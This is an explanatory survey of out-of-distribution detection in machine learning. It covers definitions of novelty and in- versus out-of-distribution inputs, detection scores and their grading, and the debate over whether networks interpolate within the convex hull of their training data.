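# Input Sets versus Input Spaces: Recognising Inputs Unlike Anything Seen in Training

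## Training sets, input spaces and what counts as a new input

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise inputs unlike the ones a model learned from. A model learns from a finite collection of examples but returns an answer for any input of the right format. If someone uploads a selfie to an app that sorts photographs of food, an ordinary classifier will assign it to a food category because it has no other categories. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and say the app should instead detect that the picture is not food and decline to classify it. They date the field's name to 2017, although statisticians had been detecting outliers for decades before that.

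Whether an input is "unlike" the training examples depends on what one compares it with. The *input space* is the collection of all inputs a model could receive. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so its input space has 256^3072 members, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of these images look like static. The *training set* is the collection of examples the model learns from. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has a training set of 50,000 images.

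Researchers assume that a random source, called the *distribution*, produced the training examples and makes some inputs more probable than others. The *support* is the region of the input space where that source can produce inputs. Researchers can observe only the training set, not the distribution or its support. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the source of the training data from the source of the queries the model will later face. Classical learning theory assumes the two are the same, which the paper treats as a special case.

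A photograph taken this morning is new relative to any training set collected last year, but not relative to the input space, which already contained it. It is new relative to the training distribution if the source of the training data could not have produced it. For a model trained on photographs of pets, another photograph of a cat is unseen but ordinary, while a chest X-ray is new relative to the distribution as well.

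### Novelty as set membership

The strictest definition uses only the training set. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, start from an *indicator function*, which returns 1 for members of a known set and 0 for everything else:

$$I_t(x) = 1 \ \text{ when } x \in K_t, \qquad I_t(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $K_t$ is the set of things known at time $t$, and $x$ is novel at time $t$ if the function returns 0. The known set grows over time, so an input that is novel today becomes known once someone records it.

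If the known set is the training set, this definition is exact and needs no assumptions about where the data came from. It also counts every unseen input as new, even a copy of a training photograph with one pixel slightly darker. A system that rejected every new input in this sense could only look up stored answers, which is not why people train neural networks. Prijatelj and colleagues present this definition as the simplest case. They also allow prior knowledge to enlarge the known set and a graded measure of difference to replace exact matching.

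### Adding a measure and a threshold

The graded version comes from Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. Their framework compares a new item $w'$ with every item $w$ in the record of past experience $E_t$, using a *dissimilarity function* $D$, and counts it as novel if even the closest match is too far away:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D(w, w') > \delta$$

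The threshold $\delta$ sets how much difference to tolerate. The dissimilarity $D$ depends on the task and need not be a geometric distance. It can be zero for two distinct items that count as the same for the task.

Boult and colleagues apply this kind of test to the world, to the system's observations and to its own processing. *World novelty* is a difference in the state of the world itself. *Observation novelty* is a difference in what reaches the system through its sensors. *Agent novelty* occurs when the system cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or maps it to a state reserved for the unfamiliar. Their running example is CartPole, a simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The world includes gravity, masses and forces, but the program receives only four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and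 angular velocity. If a second cart is out of view and affects nothing, any change to it is novel in the world but *imperceptible* to the program. A transmission glitch produces a new observation of a familiar world, which they call *faux* novelty.

For recognising new inputs, the important case is *ignored* novelty, where the world or the observation is new but the system's internal state does not register it. In a neural network, this internal state is the *representation*, the list of numbers (features) that the network computes from an input before giving its answer. When the food classifier labels a selfie as pizza with high confidence, the camera has captured enough information to tell them apart, but that information is lost inside the network.

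Boult and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the framework, which is that the system does not have the true dissimilarity function. It must learn one from data or use a fixed approximation chosen by its programmers. In *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), for example, the record of experience is the training set, plus indirect information from a separate validation set that helps to fix the threshold. The relevant novelties in the world are new characters, new writers and new page backgrounds. The researchers had to draw up that list themselves, because a collection of handwriting does not determine whether a familiar letter in an unfamiliar hand counts as new.

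Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, object to defining novelty by experience, because two systems with different histories could then never face "the same" novelty, which would make them hard to compare. They instead define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any system has encountered. That definition suits test design, but whether an input is new to a single trained model depends on the model's history, because the training set is its only experience.

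### Sixteen images

A toy input space shows how much the choice of measure matters. It contains the 16 possible images of 2 by 2 pixels in which each pixel is white (0) or black (1). Each image is written as four digits, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The training set is 0000, 0001 and 1111.

| An image counts as known if it ... | New images |
|---|---|
| is identical to a training image | 13 |
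| differs from some training image in at most one pixel | 3 (0110, 1010, 1100) |
| differs from some training image in at most two pixels | 0 |
| has the same number of black pixels as some training image | 10 |
| has the same top-left pixel as some training image | 0 |

All of these rules use the same three examples, and none of them is a mistake. If the task is to say whether the top-left corner is dark, the last rule is the sensible one, and the training set already covers everything that matters. Oddly, the one-pixel rule counts 0011, 0101 and 1001 as familiar and the other three images with two black pixels as new, merely because the training image with one black pixel happened to be 0001. Had it been 1000, the new images would have been 0011, 0101 and 0110.

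A distribution's support could supply the missing rule, but more than one distribution can produce the training set. If the source picks evenly among all 16 images, its support is the whole space, and the 13 unseen images all lie within it. If the source picks evenly among only the six images with zero, one or four black pixels, then 0010, 0100 and 1000 are unseen but within the support, and the other ten images lie outside it. The six-image source gives that particular training sequence a probability of 1 in 216, against 1 in 4,096 for the 16-image source. But a source that picks evenly among only the three training images gives it a higher probability still, 1 in 27. Picking whichever source fits the samples best therefore reduces to set membership, so any broader notion of the familiar has to come from something besides the samples.

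### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training set, whether or not that exact input was in the set. It is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the detection task in these terms in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Definitions vary in how different the other source must be. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, require only that the two sources have different joint distributions of inputs and labels. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detection methods, report finding no formal definition in earlier work and propose a much stricter one. For any share below 100%, there must be a region that contains that share of the other source's output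 and essentially none of the training source's. The 16-image source is OOD relative to the six-image source under the loose definition but not under the strict one, because more than a third of the 16-image source's output could also have come from the six-image source.

Both definitions depend on an input's source, which cannot always be determined from the input alone. The image 0001 could have come from either source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when two supports overlap like this. Some researchers therefore use regions of the input space instead. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines one part of the space as ID and everything outside it as OOD. This gives each input a definite status, but someone has to decide where the boundary lies.

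Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how awkward that is. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and watched a classifier's accuracy fall from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At which step did the images leave the distribution? Guérin and colleagues see no objective answer, and conclude that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously ID. (Even ordinary test images, they point out, tend to fall outside the *convex hull* of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it.)

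The kind of difference matters as well as the amount. A *semantic shift* introduces classes absent from training. A *covariate shift* changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, so $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, changes while $P(Y|X)$, the distribution of labels given an input, stays the same. For a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass, Tamang and colleagues give a dog in a raincoat against a dark background as an example of covariate shift and a fox as an example of semantic shift. They locate the change in semantic shift in $P(Y|X)$, whereas Yang and colleagues locate it in $P(Y)$, though both give the same sort of examples.

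Researchers disagree more seriously about whether a covariate shift should make an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues classify a blurry photo of a dog as ID, since the right answer is still "dog". *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating such images as OOD contradicts a main purpose of machine learning, which is to handle inputs from beyond the training distribution. Yang and colleagues mostly agree, but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a designer may want the model to answer only on images just like those it was trained on. Much of this disagreement is about what a system should do with such an input. If OOD means "from a different source", the blurry photo is OOD, and whether to refuse it is a separate decision that depends on the use.

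*Near-OOD* and *far-OOD* are even looser terms. Li and colleagues use "near" for unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes in some way, and "far" for more distinct ones. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also look obviously different. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* requires a minimum distance between the supports for "far". *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) observes that "near" typically just means hard to detect. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD collections by content, with photographs of other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand categories are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD collections by how well existing detectors performed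 on them. The result that detectors do worse on near-OOD data is therefore nearly circular for ImageNet, though not for CIFAR-10.

### Scores and how to grade them

A detector computes a *detection score* for each input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the input is OOD. A simple and still competitive score is the *maximum softmax probability*. The classifier assigns a probability to each class it knows, with the probabilities summing to 1, and the score is the highest of these. A low score suggests that the input is OOD.

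Two numbers summarise how well a score separates OOD inputs from ID inputs. *AUROC* is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more novel than a random ID input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers print these as 50 and 100. *FPR@95*, where lower is better, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

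In the sixteen-image example, suppose the six-image source is ID and the other ten images are OOD, and each image's score is the number of pixels in which it differs from its nearest training image. Three of the ID images score 0 and three score 1. Of the OOD images, seven score 1 and three score 2. The OOD image scores higher in 39 of the 60 possible pairs, and 21 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 49.5/60, or 0.825. Despite this respectable AUROC, FPR@95 is 70%, because any threshold that accepts at least 95% of ID images must also accept the seven OOD images that score 1.

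If we instead score each image by how far its count of black pixels is from the nearest count in the same training set, the AUROC becomes 1 and FPR@95 becomes 0. The new score happens to match the rule behind the source. If the source had been uniform over all 16 images, the same score would have flagged ten out of every sixteen ordinary inputs.

The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which class is called positive. The definition above treats ID as positive, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the pixel-difference score, FPR@95 is 70% under the first definition and 50% under the second. AUROC is the same under both.

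### Neighbouring fields

Several older research areas cover nearly the same problem, and Yang and colleagues explain how they differ. *Anomaly detection* treats everything normal as one group and flags departures from it, whether in content or in appearance. A typical use is inspecting factory parts for defects. *Novelty detection* looks for members of new classes, usually so that they can be learned from. *Open-set recognition* must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject those from unknown classes. With handwritten digits, an anomaly detector might learn a single digit and flag the other nine. An open-set recogniser might learn six digits, and would then have to name those six and reject the other four. OOD detection on classification tasks is very close to open-set recognition; the main difference is that its tests usually take the unknown inputs from a separate data set.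 *Outlier detection* has no training phase and picks the odd members out of a collection that is available in full from the start.

Authors draw these boundaries inconsistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) criticises this inconsistency, and calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty. That distinction does not match the one Yang and colleagues draw. Li and colleagues add that an anomaly may be a rare input from the same source as the training data, in which case the distribution has not shifted.

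### Recognising a new input and answering it correctly

Recognising that an input is new is a different ability from *generalisation*, which is answering new inputs correctly. Guérin and colleagues make this distinction precise by defining a model's *scope* as the set of inputs it answers correctly. The scope and the in-distribution (ID) region overlap only partly. Some OOD inputs fall within the scope, such as an over-bright image of a cat that the classifier still labels as a cat, and some ID inputs fall outside it because the model gets them wrong. A new input guarantees a wrong answer only when it belongs to a class the model has no label for.

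Some novelty in CartPole is harmless too. Boult and colleagues found that a program tuned to one world balanced the pole just as well after reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of its pushes, even though its internal simulation still used the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart was also novel by their measure, but unlike the other changes, it hurt the program's performance and called for a different action.

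In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish a further region, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions for which the designers intend the system. This domain need not match the training data. For a model that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft, they started with 12,212 synthetic training images. Only 64% fell within the approach path and aircraft angles that the design specified, and they discarded the rest. Their OOD monitor checks four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images.

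The runway model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 uncorrupted test images. The monitor rejected a similar share, 19.1%, but the model had handled nearly four in five of the rejected images correctly, and errors on 16.1% of all images still got through. When Dario and colleagues added the mildest of three levels of noise, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the model was still right on 68%. Under a medium frosted-glass blur, the model failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those failures.

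The monitor is deliberately simple, and a better choice of properties would presumably have detected the blur. The rest of the mismatch would remain even with a perfect OOD detector, which would also have rejected the noisy images that the model handled correctly and accepted every familiar image that it got wrong.

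## Where new samples lie relative to the training samples

The runway monitor accepts an image if each of its four measured properties falls within its usual range, which turns several thousand training images into a solid box in a four-dimensional space. Any detector with a score and a threshold also defines a region, made up of the inputs that pass the threshold. The training samples are isolated points, and they do not determine how to fill the space between and around them. Even on a line, one sensible method can accept a new point that another rejects.

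### From samples to a region

Take four training samples on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and two new points, at 4 and 6.5.

The *convex hull* contains every weighted average of the samples. A point $x$ lies in the hull of $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if some choice of weights gives

$$x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_N x_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_N = 1$$

Here the hull is the interval from 0 to 6. A test based on the hull accepts 4 and rejects 6.5, even though 6.5 is only half a unit from a training sample and 4 is in the middle of the widest gap, between 2 and 6. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of environmental pollutants, warns that parts of a hull may contain little or no data, but adds that researchers usually find estimates there more acceptable than estimates outside the hull.

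Balls of radius 1 around each sample reverse both answers. They cover the intervals from −1 to 3 and from 5 to 7, so they accept 6.5 and reject 4. Balls of radius 2 accept both, and nothing in the four samples favours one radius over the other.

Another option is the smallest single ball that encloses all the samples. On a line it coincides with the hull, but in more dimensions it is larger. For two samples in a plane, the hull is the segment that joins them and the ball is a disc with that segment as its diameter. Since one stray sample can inflate the ball enormously, David Tax and Robert Duin's *support vector data description* lets the ball leave samples out at a price. It chooses a centre $a$ and a radius $R$ to minimise

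$$R^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the squared distance of sample $i$ from the centre exceeds $R^2$, and $C$ is the penalty per unit of excess. With $C = 1$, the ball contains all four samples. With $C = 0.4$, the optimal ball has centre 2.6 and radius 1.6, so it accepts 4 but excludes the training samples at 0 and 6.

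The *one-class support vector machine*, from Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues, can produce regions of almost any shape. In its usual form it places a bump on each training sample, adds the bumps up with weights $\alpha_i$, and accepts every point where the sum reaches a threshold $\rho$:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \exp(-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2) \ge \rho$$

The method chooses the weights and the threshold together. In the abstract space that the bumps define, the threshold is a plane that separates the samples from the origin by the widest possible margin. A larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower. On the line, narrow bumps produce a region that fits closely around the cluster, plus a separate, tiny region around the sample at 6. Very wide bumps produce the hull again.

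| Construction | Region it accepts | 4 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0 to 6 | accepts | rejects |
| Balls of radius 1 | −1 to 3 and 5 to 7 | rejects | accepts |
| Smallest enclosing ball | 0 to 6 | accepts | rejects |
| Support vector data description, $C = 0.4$ | 1 to 4.2 | accepts | rejects |
| One-class SVM keeping all samples, $\gamma = 1$ | 0 to 2, and almost nothing else but 6 itself | rejects | rejects |
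| One-class SVM keeping all samples, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0 to 6 | accepts | rejects |

### Penalising what a classifier accepts

Ordinary classifiers err in the other direction. A linear classifier cuts the space in two with a plane and accepts everything on one side, however far it is from any training sample. In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of this excess, *open space risk*. If $f(x)$ is 1 where the classifier accepts $x$ and 0 elsewhere, the risk is

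$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

where $S$ is a large ball around all the samples and $O$, the open space, is the part of it far from any of them. In words, it is the share of the accepted volume that has no training data nearby.

Suppose that "far" means more than 1 unit from the nearest training sample. The hull on the line accepts a length of 6, of which the 2 units between 3 and 5 are open space, so its risk is 1/3. The balls of radius 1 have no risk, by construction. A classifier that accepts every number above −1 has a risk of about 94% if $S$ extends 100 units either side of 3, and the figure approaches 100% as $S$ grows. Scheirer and colleagues proposed minimising open space risk together with the error on the training data. Their first algorithm adds a second plane parallel to the first, which confines a class to the slab between them. This reduces open space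 risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the slab is still infinite in every direction along the planes. The risk also depends on the meaning of "far". If it means more than 2 units away, the hull's risk drops to zero.

A blog post, *Open-Category Classification*, proposes something similar for neural networks. A classifier would have an extra label, "unknown", and its training would penalise the share of the input space, $V(f)$, to which it gives any other label. In its additive form, the loss on a training example $x$ with label $y$ is

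$$L(y, f(x)) + \lambda R(\theta) + h(V(f))$$

where $L$ measures the error, $R$ penalises complicated settings of the weights $\theta$, and $h$ scales the volume up to a size that matters. The complexity term is there because the smallest region that contains the training set is the training set itself. A comment under the post considers multiplying the error by the volume instead, and then points out the flaw: a classifier that calls everything unknown would have no volume and therefore no loss.

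The volume also has to be measured, which is easy for a decision tree because each leaf corresponds to a known number of inputs. For a neural network on colour images, there are too many possible inputs to enumerate, and random sampling yields almost nothing but static. The post's preferred alternative is to compress images into a few continuous coordinates with an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short code) and measure the volume in those coordinates. It suggests trying this first on an input space small enough to enumerate, but reports no experiment.

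For the four samples on the line, the hull and the balls of radius 1 both have a total length of 6. A volume penalty is therefore the same for both, even though each new point lies in only one of them. The problem is worse in pixel space. Nearly all images look like static, so a cat classifier that rejects static already accepts almost no volume, and accepting every photograph of a fox or a sofa would add almost none. Measuring volume in the compressed code avoids this, provided the code separates foxes from cats. The post includes a version of this condition, which is that the code needs enough room for unfamiliar inputs to land away from the known classes.

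### How many samples it takes to fill a hull

In two or three dimensions, the convex hull of the training samples is a reasonable first guess at where the data lie, and researchers have long called a prediction *interpolation* if the input is inside the hull and *extrapolation* if it is outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation in this sense almost never happens above about 100 dimensions.

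*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* begins with a theorem about $N$ samples drawn uniformly from a solid ball in $d$ dimensions. As stated there, the chance that a new sample from the same ball lands in the convex hull of the $N$ samples tends to 1 as $d$ grows if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. At $d = 100$ this threshold is about $10^{13}$ samples. The stated threshold is much too low, and even a correct one would only be a guide at a given $d$, because the result is asymptotic.

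A short argument shows why. If $x$ is a weighted average of the samples, at least one sample $y$ must lie as far out as $x$ in the direction of $x$, or the average could not reach that far. This means that $x$ lies inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the big ball to $y$. That smaller ball has at most half the radius, and hence at most $2^{-d}$ of the volume. With $N$ samples,

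$$P(x \in \text{hull}) \le N \cdot 2^{-d}$$

For $10^{13}$ samples in 100 dimensions, the bound is about $10^{-17}$. The number $2^{d/2}$ applies to a related event, that no sample lies in the hull of the others. There are about $N^2$ pairs of a sample and another that might cover it, so this event is likely unless $N^2$ is comparable to $2^d$ or larger.

Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) prove the correct thresholds for a new sample in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*. For the solid ball, the threshold is about $d^{d/2}$ samples, which at $d = 100$ is roughly $10^{100}$. For a Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in every direction, it is about $e^{d/2}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$. For a solid cube, *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) quotes earlier work that puts it at about $2.14^d$, or $10^{33}$.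 The correct thresholds strengthen Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion despite the slip.

A blog post also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* repeats one of the paper's simulations with Gaussian samples. In two dimensions, a new sample has about an even chance of falling inside the convex hull of 10 samples. In seven dimensions, it takes around 250 samples to give the same chance.

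Images have thousands of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, so they are often pictured as lying on a *manifold*, a smooth curved surface of low dimension inside the high-dimensional pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this low dimension makes new samples more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training samples. They sampled from a bent one-dimensional curve placed in spaces of increasing dimension, and the number of training samples needed for an even chance still grew exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space. When they instead sampled from a Gaussian confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it made no difference. The number needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds all the data, which is also the dimension of the hull.

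New samples can lie outside the convex hull of the training samples even when the data is one-dimensional. A circle is one-dimensional, since a single angle locates any point on it. But the hull of training samples drawn from a circle is a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside it, even with a million training samples.

### Measurements on images

Balestriero and colleagues also counted how many test images fall inside the hull of a real training set, since real images are neither uniform nor Gaussian. They used MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet, and started with a few pixels from the centre of each image. As they added pixels, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially and became negligible well before they reached the full image.

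A network might still arrange its *features* so that new images fall among the training images. A further count tested this on 10, 20 or 30 features selected at random from the 512 in ResNet-18, a standard image network. The comparisons were the same network with random weights and a plain random projection of the pixels.

| Test images inside the hull, with 10 / 20 / 30 dimensions | Random projection | Untrained ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet |
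|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% / 12% / 0% | 94% / 21% / 0% | 95% / 52% / 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% / 41% / 15% | 88% / 23% / 0% | 92% / 21% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% / 48% / 22% | 91% / 30% / 3% | 90% / 26% / 1% |

If an image is a weighted average of training images in all 512 features, it is the same average in any 30 of them. An image outside the training images' hull in 30 features is therefore also outside it in all 512. So at least 99% of ImageNet's test images are outside the hull in the trained network's full set of features.

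Training changes the results very little, which is more surprising. On ImageNet, the trained network and the one with random weights give nearly the same figures, though only the trained one can classify the images. At 20 and 30 dimensions, the random projection keeps more images inside the hull than either network. On MNIST, the trained network has the highest share at 30 dimensions, but that 14% varies by about 12 points with the choice of features. Learned features must therefore be useful for some reason other than bringing new images into the hull.

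Earlier in the same year, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had asked how far outside the images lie. For each test image $x$, Yousefzadeh found the closest point of the hull by choosing the weights $\lambda_i$ that minimise

$$\Big\| x - \sum_i \lambda_i x_i \Big\|^2$$

under the same constraints as before. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside, both in pixels and in wavelets (coefficients that describe an image by its detail at different scales). For CIFAR-10, the same was true in the last 64 features of a trained ResNet.

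In pixel space, CIFAR-10's test images lie a moderate distance from the hull of its training set. The hull is 13,621 units across at its widest, and two training images are on average 4,838 apart. The farthest test image is about 3,500 from the hull, and Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) report in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* that the average distance is 10% of the hull's diameter. The nearest point of the hull is typically a blend of a few training images, 26 in one example. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the distances grew by orders of magnitude. Test photographs are thus outside the hull but much closer to it than arbitrary points would be. This is some evidence that they share a source with the training images, which a yes-or-no test of hull membership would miss.

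The results differ for data with fewer independent columns. In a data set from FICO, a credit-scoring company, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found 46% of test cases inside the hull and the rest only slightly outside. Simple models do as well as neural networks on that task, and the researchers suggest that deep learning's advantage may lie in tasks that require extrapolation. Their comparison covers only a couple of data sets, which also differ in many other ways.

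### The interpolation dispute

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the models people use are always extrapolating. They argue that the usual view of extrapolation as a sign of difficulty must be wrong, because these models often perform very well, and that the field needs a geometric definition of extrapolation that tracks performance.

Yousefzadeh accepts the old definition and concludes that the training procedure affects how a model behaves outside the hull of its training samples. In one example, a polynomial curve of degree seven separates two groups of points perfectly. Adding higher-degree terms changes the curve outside the hull but leaves its shape among the points alone, so infinitely many curves fit the same samples and differ farther out. Small neural networks behaved the same way once they had enough neurons to fit the data (about 30 in this case), and the training procedure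 determined which solution resulted. Yousefzadeh also separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set, such as a new photograph of a cat, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as a liver scan shown to a classifier of everyday objects. OOD detection concerns the second kind, but the hull can't be used to distinguish the two because both images lie outside it.

Others reply that the convex hull is the wrong test for interpolation. François Chollet, who wrote the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, holds that networks interpolate along the learned manifold. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits overlays one on the other, but moving along the manifold between them passes through shapes that still look like digits. In a passage of the book reposted as *Why deep learning works*, Chollet attributes generalisation mostly to the structure of information in the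 real world and rather little to the models themselves. A network that has learned the manifold can interpolate between known points on it but fails on inputs that lie off it.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested whether new samples lie inside the hull of the training samples. The study used small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 128 features in the last hidden layer, and trained an autoencoder to compress those features to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. The reconstructed features were then fed back into the rest of the classifier. With 8 numbers, and sometimes with 4, the classifier was as accurate as before, so those numbers contained nearly all the information it used. In these compressed coordinates, almost all test samples lay inside the hull of the training samples. The better networks also needed fewer dimensions.

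Yousefzadeh and Mollick had already answered this kind of objection by saying that nobody had found a feature space in which test images fall inside the hull, and by pointing to their own 64-dimensional features, where none did. Bonnasse-Gahot seems to have found such a space, but the two results are compatible, and the number of dimensions explains most of both. By Bonnet and colleagues' threshold, Gaussian data in 64 dimensions would need about $10^{14}$ samples to fill their hull, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. In seven dimensions, the hull of a few hundred samples contains half of the new ones. With an 8-dimensional code, most test samples would therefore fall inside the hull even if the network had learned nothing interesting about how they relate. At 16 dimensions, Bonnasse-Gahot found only about half inside.

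More fundamentally, counting cannot settle the dispute because a nonlinear change of coordinates changes which points are averages of which others. For example, a new point on a circle lies between its neighbours if points are recorded by angle, but the same point lies outside their convex hull if points are recorded by horizontal and vertical position. Whether a network interpolates therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and the two sides choose differently.

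*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) supports interpolation on different grounds. It represents each input by how the network's output would respond to small changes in the weights. After the network was trained on some of the digits, those digits formed clearly separate clusters in this space, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. In another test, accuracy was poor even for inputs close to the training distribution and worse for those farther away. A new class with no cluster of its own is also hard to detect as new.

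Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, compare a new input with the training data by the patterns they share, rather than by the hull. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining a pattern as any regularity that allows a shorter description than listing every pixel. Philosophers of science distinguish a theory that *predicts* a fact from one that *accommodates* it, meaning that someone built the theory to fit it. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects a model for patterns in the data and not for individual inputs. They therefore count a correct answer to an unseen ID input as accommodation, because the input has the same patterns as the training set, at least in the ideal case. An OOD input shares only some of those patterns, so a correct answer is part accommodation and part prediction, while a correct answer to an input that shared none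 would be luck.

Pizzochero and Ratti give the example of a network that detects breast cancer metastases in small images of lymph node tissue. They trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital. On unseen slides from the same hospital, it ranked a metastatic image above a healthy one 98% of the time. On slides from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently, it did so 94% of the time. They infer that images from the two hospitals share the patterns that mark metastasis but differ in their other patterns.

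This supports Chollet's side better than hull counts do. A test image can fall outside the hull, as nearly all do, and still contain only the kinds of patterns found in the training set. But the argument starts from knowing which inputs are ID, which is what a detector has to determine. For a new image of unknown origin, someone must first find out which patterns it shares with the training set.

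### Position and error

Hull membership cannot predict which CIFAR-10 test images a classifier will get wrong, because all of them lie outside the hull. A decent classifier still gets more than 90% of them right. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick moved each test image to the nearest point of the hull, which turns extrapolation into interpolation by the usual definition, accuracy fell to 33%. Many of the moved images are vague blends that people would also struggle to recognise, so the result doesn't show that classifiers generally do badly inside a hull, only that being inside it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

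Bonnasse-Gahot's 16-dimensional codes allow a fairer test, because about half of the test samples lie inside the hull and half outside. Bonnasse-Gahot regressed correctness on hull membership and on distance to the nearest training sample. Distance was the main predictor, while the effect of membership was inconsistent across networks and data sets. Samples just outside the hull but near a training sample were usually classified correctly, and samples inside the hull but far from any training sample did worse. The exception was the fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly overall and gave different results under some measures of distance. In the example of the line, these findings favour the balls over the hull.

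Chemists have come to a similar view of models that estimate the energy of a group of atoms. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) finds that such models make almost all their predictions outside the hull, and proposes judging reliability by the density of training samples near the new sample. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes using the hull to tell ID from OOD samples, but cautions that in high dimensions this would classify most of the space as OOD.

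Distance from the training samples is a better guide than the hull, but it isn't always reliable. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies models that learn a numerical function from noisy samples and then face inputs from a distant distribution. As the training set grew, the models' error on these distant inputs kept shrinking, though more slowly than their error on familiar inputs. The result holds only if the function is sufficiently regular, and how far the inputs may shift depends on how regular it is. A smooth function's values in one region can be used to infer something about its values elsewhere, but the same may not be true of the boundary between two kinds of object.

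Pizzochero and Ratti measured each image's average distance to its $k$ nearest training images in the features of their metastasis network, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For images from the second hospital, with $k = 10$, the median distance was 0.11 where the network was right and 0.19 where it was wrong. Detectors also use nearest-neighbour distance as a score, but here the distances for right and wrong answers overlap considerably. A detector that rejected every image above 0.21 would reject a tenth of the right answers and still miss more than half of the errors.

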